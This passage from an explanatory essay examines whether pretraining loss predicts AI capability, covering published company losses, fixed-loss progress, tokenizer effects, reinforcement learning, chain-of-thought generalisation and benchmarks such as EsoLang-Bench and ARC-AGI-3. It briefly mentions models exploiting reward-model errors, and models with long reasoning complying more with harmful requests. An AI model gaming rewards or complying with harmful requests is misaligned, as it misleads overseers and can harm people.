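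Later work is more encouraging about models that share a corpus and a training method. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that such models scored about the same on a range of tests when they had the same loss, whatever their size. On some tests, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a threshold. Meta's Llama 3 team forecast its largest model's loss on the correct answers to a science test, then used that to forecast the model's accuracy. The accuracy forecast was only slightly too low. But Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed published data in 2025 and found that test scores scaled predictably in only 39% of cases.

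### OpenAI's loss figures

Until late 2026, outsiders had little chance to compare loss with ability in the strongest models, because leading companies rarely published their losses. On 22 November, OpenAI published losses for 13 base models since GPT-3.5, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI measured every model on the same held-out sample of its own code.

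Pachocki proposed that companies use this measure to set shared limits on AI development. The post links levels of log-perplexity to abilities, which 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists as follows:

| Log-perplexity | Ability |
|---|---|
| about 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective reasoning in writing |
| below 0.80 | Major advances in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
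| about 0.76 | Solving open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Unknown |

Small differences in average prediction error add up over a passage. If the logarithms are natural, a drop from 0.99 to 0.76 per token means the later model gives the actual text of a 100-token function about ten billion times the probability that the earlier model did.

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but adds, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim, 2026). The forecast is based on new abilities having appeared at earlier losses.

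Pachocki matched abilities to losses after OpenAI had observed both. The models with lower losses also came later and had newer post-training. The models that solved open problems had a loss of about 0.76, but nobody knows whether a base model with that loss would have solved them with the post-training methods of 2023. Pachocki acknowledges part of this difficulty. Written-out reasoning greatly improves what a model can do, but it does not lower the perplexity, as overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports.

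### Models with equal loss and unequal scores

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own losses and a set of counterexamples. These compare loss with a capability index, which is a single score fitted to a model's results on many benchmarks. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the figures:

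| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, presumably because OpenAI built them on the same or very similar base models, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. These gaps are too large to be noise in the index. Epoch AI, which publishes the original index, gives o1 a score of 142.7, with a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7.

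Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's test text, while their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Kaplan attributes such gains mainly to reinforcement learning, which barely changes the loss.

The examples are convincing, but they don't make the loss irrelevant. o1 and o3 are reasoning models and GPT-4.5 is not, so it is fairer to compare GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score is 10 points higher, as Pachocki would expect. But OpenAI released GPT-4.5 nine months after GPT-4o, so better post-training may account for some of the 10 points.

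Large differences in loss also track the index more reliably than small ones. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November had the company's lowest loss, 0.225, and its highest score, 186.3. Its recent models show only a minor reversal. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 versus 0.243) but also a lower score (175.8 versus 177.4), and that 1.6-point gap could easily be noise.

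Both companies' recent models have much lower losses and much higher scores than their 2023 models. But almost everything else about their training has also improved, so the overall trend can't show how much of the gain in scores comes from better prediction.

### Progress at a fixed loss

One way to separate lower loss from other improvements is to compare models with the same loss but different release dates. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, did this statistically in November 2026 for 19 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranged from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula of the form

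$$\text{index} = a - b \times (\text{log-perplexity of the base model}) + c \times (\text{release date in years}).$$

The best value of $c$ was 6.9 (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), which means that a model should score about 6.9 points higher than one with the same loss released a year earlier. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

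The formula fits well, with the loss and the release date together accounting for 90% of the variation in scores among these 19 models ($R^2$ = 0.90). This figure doesn't show how much of the variation the loss accounts for alone, or how accurately the formula would predict a new model's score. The effect of the release date combines everything that improved with time, such as reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and perhaps training aimed more closely at the benchmarks.

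The rate may also vary. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in less than a year between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss. This was about three times Ivanov's rate. Reasoning models first appeared during that period, and all of Ivanov's models came later. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if companies limited their models' losses and put all their effort into other methods.

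Still, this is the best available estimate of how much progress the loss does not measure. In this sample, roughly half of the progress would have happened even if prediction had not improved.

### The acceleration of 2026

OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in early 2026. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data and found that it fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

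Before the break, the loss had barely changed for years. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart, differed little in loss, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

OpenAI's loss began falling faster in February 2026. If loss were a good predictor of ability, ability should have accelerated too, but according to Techkoll, neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index shows a matching break. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. If that pace held both before and after February 2026, each fall of 0.01 in OpenAI's loss went with a gain of 6.4 points before then and only 0.9 afterwards, so no fixed conversion from loss to ability could fit both periods.

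In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggested an explanation. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example when they reason at length before answering. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when the base model's loss barely changes. The indices don't limit how many tokens a model uses, so before 2026 they may have reflected such gains when the loss didn't. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

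The size of a point on the index depends on the statistical model that Epoch uses to combine benchmarks, so abilities may have improved by different amounts each year even though the index rose by a steady 14 points a year.

The break in OpenAI's curve may also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this concern and that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small, but he doubts that an artefact explains the shape. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. It was measured on different text, so a quirk of OpenAI's sample probably isn't the whole explanation. METR suggests that the break is less visible in Anthropic's curve partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

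### Why published losses are hard to compare

Anthropic's losses run from 0.313 for its first Claude model to 0.225, while OpenAI's run from about 0.99 to 0.732 for an unreleased model. The companies used different text, so these figures don't show that Anthropic's models predict three times as well.

Different companies' models also use different tokenizers. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. Suppose two companies' models give a 1,000-word document the same probability, with a total loss of 1,300 nats. If one tokenizer splits the document into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, the average losses are 1.00 and 0.76. This gap is about as large as the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and the models that solved open mathematical problems. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes avoids the problem,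 and several OpenAI employees replied that an adjustment would not be hard. Ivanov adjusted for tokenizers before comparing models.

The choice of text is a bigger problem, because OpenAI's sample consists of code and recent models train with more focus on code. Part of the fall in their loss could come from that focus rather than from general improvement. Ivanov tested this objection by measuring every model's loss on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material, all from after the models' training cutoffs. The three losses correlated strongly, and the main result hardly changed. That's good evidence against the objection for open-weight models, but the closed models might still have specialised more in code.

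Patel and Han had to abandon loss for a similar reason. Their models were trained on different corpora, and a fixed test text would have favoured the models whose corpus resembled it most. They instead used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, which made their results noisier.

The entropy of the text is also unknown, and only the loss above it is avoidable. The table below gives three guesses at the entropy of OpenAI's code and, for each, how much of GPT-6.2 Astra's avoidable loss a new model would remove by reaching a loss of 0.70.

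| Assumed entropy | GPT-6.2 Astra's avoidable loss | Avoidable loss at 0.70 | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.461 | 0.400 | 13% |
| 0.60 | 0.161 | 0.100 | 38% |
| 0.68 | 0.081 | 0.020 | 75% |

The same small reduction in average prediction error could be a minor improvement or could remove most of the remaining errors. Scaling laws can't show which, because the estimated floor depends heavily on the fit. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's formula to data they had recovered from one of the original paper's charts, and estimated the floor, $E$, at 1.82 instead of 1.69.

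According to 杨, Pachocki suggests that when prediction error is close to its minimum, small reductions might bring large gains in intelligence. This would be true if the remaining errors were mostly on tokens that require difficult reasoning. But some could be on trivial choices, such as whether a programmer named a variable "total" or "sum". A model could predict those better by learning programmers' habits, without becoming much better at programming.

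A company could also raise its model's loss to make the model look weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Ivanov adds that such a model would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to some tokens in ordinary text.

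A subtler version of this flaw would be harder to spot. Suppose tokens containing a Z make up 1% of the test text, and a model gives each of them a millionth of the probability it should. Its average loss rises by 0.138 nats. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that would raise the loss from 0.761 to 0.899, about the same as GPT-4o's. The model would still be just as good at any task that doesn't need the letter.

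Kaplan describes less artificial ways to raise pretraining loss, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or adding other objectives to the loss. Customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, so raising it costs a company almost nothing, whereas lowering a capability index usually means selling a worse product or lying about the results.

The loss can also fall for reasons that have little to do with general ability. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss on held-out text as quickly as possible. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7 by giving the model hints about how n-grams, or short sequences of tokens, usually continue. That improvement was larger than all the others since 2025 combined. Such hints are a legitimate way to predict text and work well when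 those sequences recur, but they would help much less in a domain whose sequences were new.

### What the average leaves out

The loss that companies publish is an average over text similar to the training corpus, so it can improve while predictions in a rare domain get worse. OpenAI used a narrower sample, its own code, so predictions in unrelated domains don't affect the published figure.

Magnusson and colleagues built their benchmark of 546 domains to reveal such differences. They found that models trained only on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, predicted text unevenly across many of the domains.

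When models are trained on the same corpus, their loss on one kind of text is often a good guide to their loss on another. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that this relationship depended mainly on the pretraining data, and that network size and even architecture made little difference. A developer who enlarges a model without changing its corpus can therefore forecast its loss on medieval charters, for example, fairly well from its average loss. But companies change their corpora between generations, and a change that lowers the loss on code may not lower the loss on charters. Ivanov's data suggests something similar on a smaller scale. The losses on the three broad mixtures of text correlated strongly, but those on individual datasets did not always.

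A model's loss on text from a domain is a better guide to its capability there than its average loss. Domain loss is useful for comparing models on the same text, but not for comparing domains, because some kinds of text, such as charters, may be less predictable than others, such as code. Measuring it also requires enough text from the domain, which may not exist for a new field of research.

Average prediction error can be a poor measure of a particular skill, because most of the tokens in the test text may not depend on that skill. Suppose the text is a collection of opinions from an unfamiliar legal system, and 2% of the tokens state the conclusions. Model A predicts the surrounding prose better than model B by 0.05 nats per token, but predicts the conclusions worse by 1 nat per token. Model A's average loss is 0.029 nats lower, so it looks like the better model for that domain, but a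 lawyer who wants to know how the courts will rule should choose model B.

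## What reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning add

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores much higher on benchmarks, largely because OpenAI trained it further with reinforcement learning. That training doesn't reward a model for matching a corpus. An argument based on next-token prediction therefore covers only part of current models' training, and the rest could change how these models handle unfamiliar problems.

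### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers needs problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. A common version works like this:

1. The model writes several complete attempts at one problem, choosing each token at random according to its own probabilities.
2. A checking program scores each attempt, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
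3. The training program compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It changes the parameters to make above-average attempts more probable and below-average ones less probable.

The changed model then makes new attempts at other problems. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the usual formula for the comparison. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

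$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. For a right attempt, the update resembles a pretraining step, except that the model wrote the text itself and the program multiplies the step by 1.73. For a wrong attempt, the step goes in the opposite direction.

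Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the goal as maximising the expected score,

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of training problems and $q$ gives the model's probabilities. Nothing in this formula compares the model's text with anyone else's. Suppose nine in ten web pages about some kind of problem use a careless method, and one in ten uses a sound one. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model copies those proportions, but the expected score is highest when it always uses the sound method.

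The training can also favour text that people rarely write. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a small base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The trained version wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, against 0.3 for the base model. Because models train on their own attempts, they also practise continuing after their own mistakes, which teacher forcing doesn't let them do.

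However, a checker can reward an attempt only if the model produces it. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a group of eight contains at least one success 57% of the time. If the chance is one in a million, only about one group in 125,000 does. In a group with no successes, every score is 0 and equals the average, so every $A_i$ is zero. As Cai and colleagues point out, the model then learns nothing from the problem.

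Like the pretraining loss, the expected score is an average over training data, so it doesn't constrain what a model does on problems that never occur in $D$. Reinforcement learning changes what the model learns to do on familiar problems, but success on unfamiliar ones still depends on how that learning generalises.

### Turning an unfamiliar problem into familiar steps

A chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer, can break an unfamiliar problem into steps the model already knows. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) gives the example of a model trained to translate from English to French and from French to German, but never from English to German. If the model writes out the French first, it only has to do the two kinds of translation it has practised.

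Liang and colleagues prove a bound on the error in such cases. Let $e_i$ be the chance that the model gets step $i$ wrong when all the text before it is correct. If the model makes no mistakes, it reaches the right answer. Otherwise there must be a first mistake, and until then everything it has written is exactly what a correct solution would contain. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $i$ is therefore at most $e_i$. Adding these chances over $T$ steps gives

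$$P(\text{wrong answer}) \le e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_T.$$

With 20 steps and a 1% error rate on each, the final answer is wrong at most 20% of the time, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent and any error makes the final answer wrong, the rate is 18.2%. If they all occur on the same 1% of problems, it is 1%. With 100 such steps, the bound reaches 100% and is no longer useful. The argument that errors compound uses much the same arithmetic, but here it supports a hopeful conclusion, because the model never has to train on a complete 20-step problem.

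The main theorem of Liang and colleagues uses the loss instead of error rates. When a model's most probable token is wrong, the right token has a probability of at most 0.5 and so a loss of at least 0.69 nats. In a step of $k$ tokens, one wrong token therefore raises the average loss to at least $0.69/k$, so the step's error rate can't exceed its expected loss times $k/0.69$. If each step has 10 tokens and an average loss of 0.001 nats per token, the error rate is at most 1.4% per step and 29% over 20 steps. Low prediction error does guarantee something about an unfamiliar task here, but only under these conditions:

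- Each step, with the correct text before it, must come from the distribution the model trained on. If the steps are somewhat unfamiliar too, the bound gains an extra term for each one.
- The text available at each step must contain everything the model needs for the next one.
- The model must always output its most probable token, instead of choosing at random.
- The model's training must have covered steps that together solve the problem.

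The proof also assumes that the division into steps is given. For a research problem in mathematics, finding a useful division may be most of the work.

To test the idea, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to transform strings of symbols using operations such as reversal and duplication. The prompt listed the operations in order. With a chain of thought, the model wrote the current string and the remaining operations after each step.

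| Training examples | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps, written out | 92% | 63% | 36% | 22% |
| Three steps, written out | 99% | 96% | 89% | 79% |
| Three steps, answer only | 76% | 30% | 11% | 5% |

Writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy on problems longer than those in training. But the model trained on single steps fell from 92% accuracy on three-step problems to 22% on nine-step problems, when a constant error rate per step would have given about 77%. The individual steps were probably less familiar to the model than they seemed, because it had never trained on prompts with several operations.

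Recording the current state in the written steps also mattered. Liang and colleagues trained some models on data in which one operation appeared only in single-step examples. When they removed the full record, these models' average accuracy on seven-step examples fell from 85% to 68%. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for route planning, where reasoning that combined coordinates with a description worked substantially better on unfamiliar maps than reasoning with either alone.

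### Where written-out reasoning failed

Zhao, Tan and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They trained models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. The models learned to apply two operations to short strings of letters, writing out the intermediate result. One operation was the rot-13 cipher, and the other moved the first letter to the end.

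The models got everything right on the pairs of operations they had trained on. When the training data contained three of the four possible pairs and the test used the fourth, the models always wrote the intermediate step correctly but got the final answer right in only 0.01% of cases. Models trained only on the cipher followed by the move wrote the wrong intermediate step when the test reversed the order, but they always gave the right answer. Both orders produce the same result, turning "APPLE" into "CCYRN", so a model can get the right answer by following the familiar order.

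Changes in length and format also caused failures. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or dropped letters to match the four letters used in training. Models trained on problems with one number of steps failed on problems with other numbers of steps. Inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the prompt lowered accuracy, and inserting them did the most damage. Fine-tuning on new material amounting to about 0.015% of the data was generally enough for a model to learn a new pair of operations quickly.

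In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objected that Zhao and colleagues' main model, with about 600,000 parameters, was far too small to support conclusions about real reasoning models. Their revised paper largely answers this objection, because they found similar patterns in models with up to 3 billion parameters and in fine-tuned versions of two existing models with 8 billion and 14 billion.

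Goedecke's other main objection is stronger. He argues that applying a fixed list of operations is computation, whereas reasoning involves choosing between approaches and abandoning those that don't work. The models had no approaches to choose between in the toy task, and no reason to write "wait, let me try something else". He also complains that the paper doesn't compare the models with people, who reason badly outside their own fields too. That is a fair complaint about the word "mirage", but it doesn't affect the error rates.

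Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound on test error that rises with the distance between the training and test distributions. Like the bound of Ben-David and colleagues for classifiers, it is only an upper limit.

Differences in setup may explain why the two sets of experiments led to conflicting conclusions. With two operations and three pairs, a model can get every training example right by learning three complete routines, so it doesn't need to learn an operation that works in any position. Liang and colleagues used five operations in many combinations, a pretrained model, and a written record of what remained to be done. This setup favored learning each step separately much more strongly. Writing out steps helps when the steps are reusable, which depends partly on the training data.

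### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right.

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt each, the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained one solves only A.

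Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts, the base version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percentage points more of the Minerva mathematics benchmark than the trained version. In another experiment, success with one attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during reinforcement learning, while pass@256 fell.

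Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Guessing is also nearly impossible in programming, where a solution has to pass every test. They found that the trained model's solutions were highly probable under the base model as well, though they checked this on only two problems. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation (training on a stronger model's written reasoning) raised the success rate at every number of attempts.

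Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined in more detail what reinforcement learning changes. They used 120 problems from a high-school mathematics competition, on which reinforcement learning had raised a small model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They generated solutions with the base model, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked token wherever the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain.

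Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, raised accuracy to 13.2%. Making the base model's probabilities more extreme did not reliably help. Using the base model's top choice at the points of disagreement, after the same opening, gave only 14.7%, so most of the gain depended on which tokens the trained model chose. These few tokens changed the text that followed, and solutions became almost twice as long. With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning can somewhat reduce the variety of a model's output.

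In one study cited by Cai and colleagues, however, longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did expand the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would do this. Cai and colleagues themselves got past the base model's limits with a little help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on the teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions may have supplied the new ideas, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find them alone.

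Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that a program choosing tokens at random would write a correct proof, given enough attempts. If a base model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts and has a 0.02% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate to 99% per step, the model solves the long problem 82% of the time. The training has only made existing skills more reliable, but someone who needs the long problem solved would count this as a new ability.

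This mechanism works best for problems made of familiar steps. It gives less reason to expect success when a problem needs an idea the base model almost never produces, because training then has almost nothing to reward.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning under changed rules

Developers can also teach a task by imitation, training the model to predict the tokens of correct answers. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared this with reinforcement learning when the rules changed after training, using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that can read images.

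In one task, the model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model had to follow directions through a city, using commands such as "north" and "east" in training and "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt included the new rule each time. Chu and colleagues started both kinds of training from the same model, which had already received some imitation training, and gave each the same amount of computation.

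| Test under the changed rule | Starting model | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, text only | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The card results measure games solved, and the direction results measure correct individual moves. Every result got worse with more imitation training and better with reinforcement learning. But the gains on cards were small, and the model still failed at least 85% of the games. Reinforcement learning failed when it started from a base model that couldn't follow the instructions, and it couldn't restore performance under the new rule in a model that had already had too much imitation training.

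Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that the problem was the training data rather than imitation. The rules in the prompt had never varied during training, so a model could ignore them and still do well. They trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". They then changed the prompt to ask for numbers instead, but still scored the answers against the old words. The models did almost as well as before, so they could still solve the puzzles and were ignoring the new instruction.

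When Lin and colleagues gave each training example its own randomly chosen command words, models trained by imitation handled new command words much better. Adding written-out reasoning to the examples also helped with larger puzzles and higher card values. With both changes, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on both tasks. However, the reasoning came from a model that Lin and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and they kept only its correct solutions. Imitation may therefore be a good way to pass on such reasoning, but this experiment doesn't show that imitation could have produced the reasoning in the first place.

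The results on changed rules resemble those for the networks that learned taxi routes, which handled unusual situations better when their training data was varied. More varied examples also removed much of the gap in the tests with changed rules, so it is hard to credit reinforcement learning with a general advantage on unfamiliar problems.

### Subjects without a checker

Programs can easily and reliably check mathematics and code, but they can't check much of what people want from a model, such as whether a legal strategy is wise or an essay is insightful. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, but says that open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be made checkable. For such tasks, developers train a second model to predict human ratings and use its scores as the reward. These scores are approximate, and the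 model being trained can learn to exploit their errors.

The alternative is to train on checkable subjects and hope that the skill transfers. Some of it does. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained base models to imitate long written reasoning, either about varied mathematics problems or about a single arithmetic game. These are the results for a model with 14 billion parameters:

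| Training examples | Competition maths | Programming | Graduate-level science | Open-ended answers (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 0.53 |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 1.42 |
| The same maths, reasoning removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 2.11 |
| Arithmetic game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 1.36 |

An arithmetic game contains no biology or programming, so the model must have learned something more general from it. Ren and colleagues think it learned habits such as checking its work and abandoning approaches that fail. The transfer depended on model size and the number of training passes. An 8-billion-parameter model gained only 3.7 points in programming and 1.9 in science from the same game. Even in the larger model, transfer from the mathematics examples looked weak after one pass through them and appeared only after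 repeated passes. Long reasoning also made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

*Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models* (Cao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar transfer from logic puzzles written in symbols to questions in ordinary language, including detective stories, with gains of up to 14.6 points. Puzzles that required deduction helped most. Both studies trained models by imitation. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved performance on tasks that don't involve reasoning, while imitation often made it worse.

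Nearly all these tests, including the ones on science and detective stories, have an answer key, so they show transfer from one checkable subject to another. The open-ended answers in Ren and colleagues' study are closer to the harder case of subjects without an answer key, and the results there look different. Long reasoning improved the score, but the same examples without the reasoning improved it more in all three models compared. This evidence is weak because the score came from a learned reward model, which may have rewarded style rather than quality.

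## Direct tests on unfamiliar problems

Researchers have to give models unfamiliar problems and count the successes, because neither the pretraining loss nor the rewards in reinforcement learning determine how a model will handle such problems. The results from 2026 are mixed. The best models solved every problem in one set when they wrote in Python, but almost none of the same problems when they wrote in obscure programming languages. Yet AI systems also settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades.

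### The same problems in obscure languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models the same 80 programming problems in Python, JavaScript and five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change them one unit at a time. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, Unlambda builds everything by applying functions to functions, and Shakespeare programs look like plays.

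The training corpora of commercial models are secret, so Sharma and Chopra estimated how rare each language is by counting the projects tagged with its name on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The problems range from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence in a list. Each prompt included the language's documentation, and a program had to give exactly the right output on all six test inputs.

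| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score of any model with any method |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

GPT-5.4 got the best result in a strange language when it could run its Befunge-98 programs and revise them up to five times. It solved nine of the 20 easiest problems and none of the harder ones. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's first attempts weren't valid programs. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, its programs usually ran, but many did the wrong thing, for example because they were off by one memory cell.

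Sharma and Chopra attribute the gap to unfamiliarity, since all seven languages can express the same algorithms, but an algorithm can be much harder to write in one language than in another. Python adds two numbers with `a + b`. A Brainfuck program has to convert the typed digits into numbers, add them one unit at a time, and convert the result back into digits. Even a programmer who knew both languages well would make more mistakes in Brainfuck. Sharma and Chopra count the languages' difficult commands as part of what makes them unfamiliar, so their test can't separate rarity from difficulty. Rarity alone doesn't explain the order of the scores, because Befunge-98 has fewer projects than Whitespace.

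Resemblance to a common language probably also matters. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study of Pyth, a very terse relative of Python, in which adding examples to the prompt raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Researchers could isolate the effect of familiarity by keeping Python's structure and replacing all its keywords and symbols. The programs would then be just as easy to write for someone who had learned the new words.

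The scores may also be out of date. Two of the five models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored below 0.5% in March on ARC-AGI-3, another test of unfamiliar problems. Newer models have since almost completely solved that test.

### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small computer games. The player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable objects, and their designers tried to make them unlike existing games. A game qualified only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished it on first contact.

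The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each completed level it is roughly

$$\left(\frac{\text{actions a typical successful person used}}{\text{actions the model used}}\right)^2,$$

so a model that needs twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. If a model finished only the first level of every game, and took three times as many actions as a person, it would score 1/9 × 1/15, or 0.7%. A score below 1% is therefore compatible with some success on the easiest levels.

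These are some of the scores on games that the foundation keeps private:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's own memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

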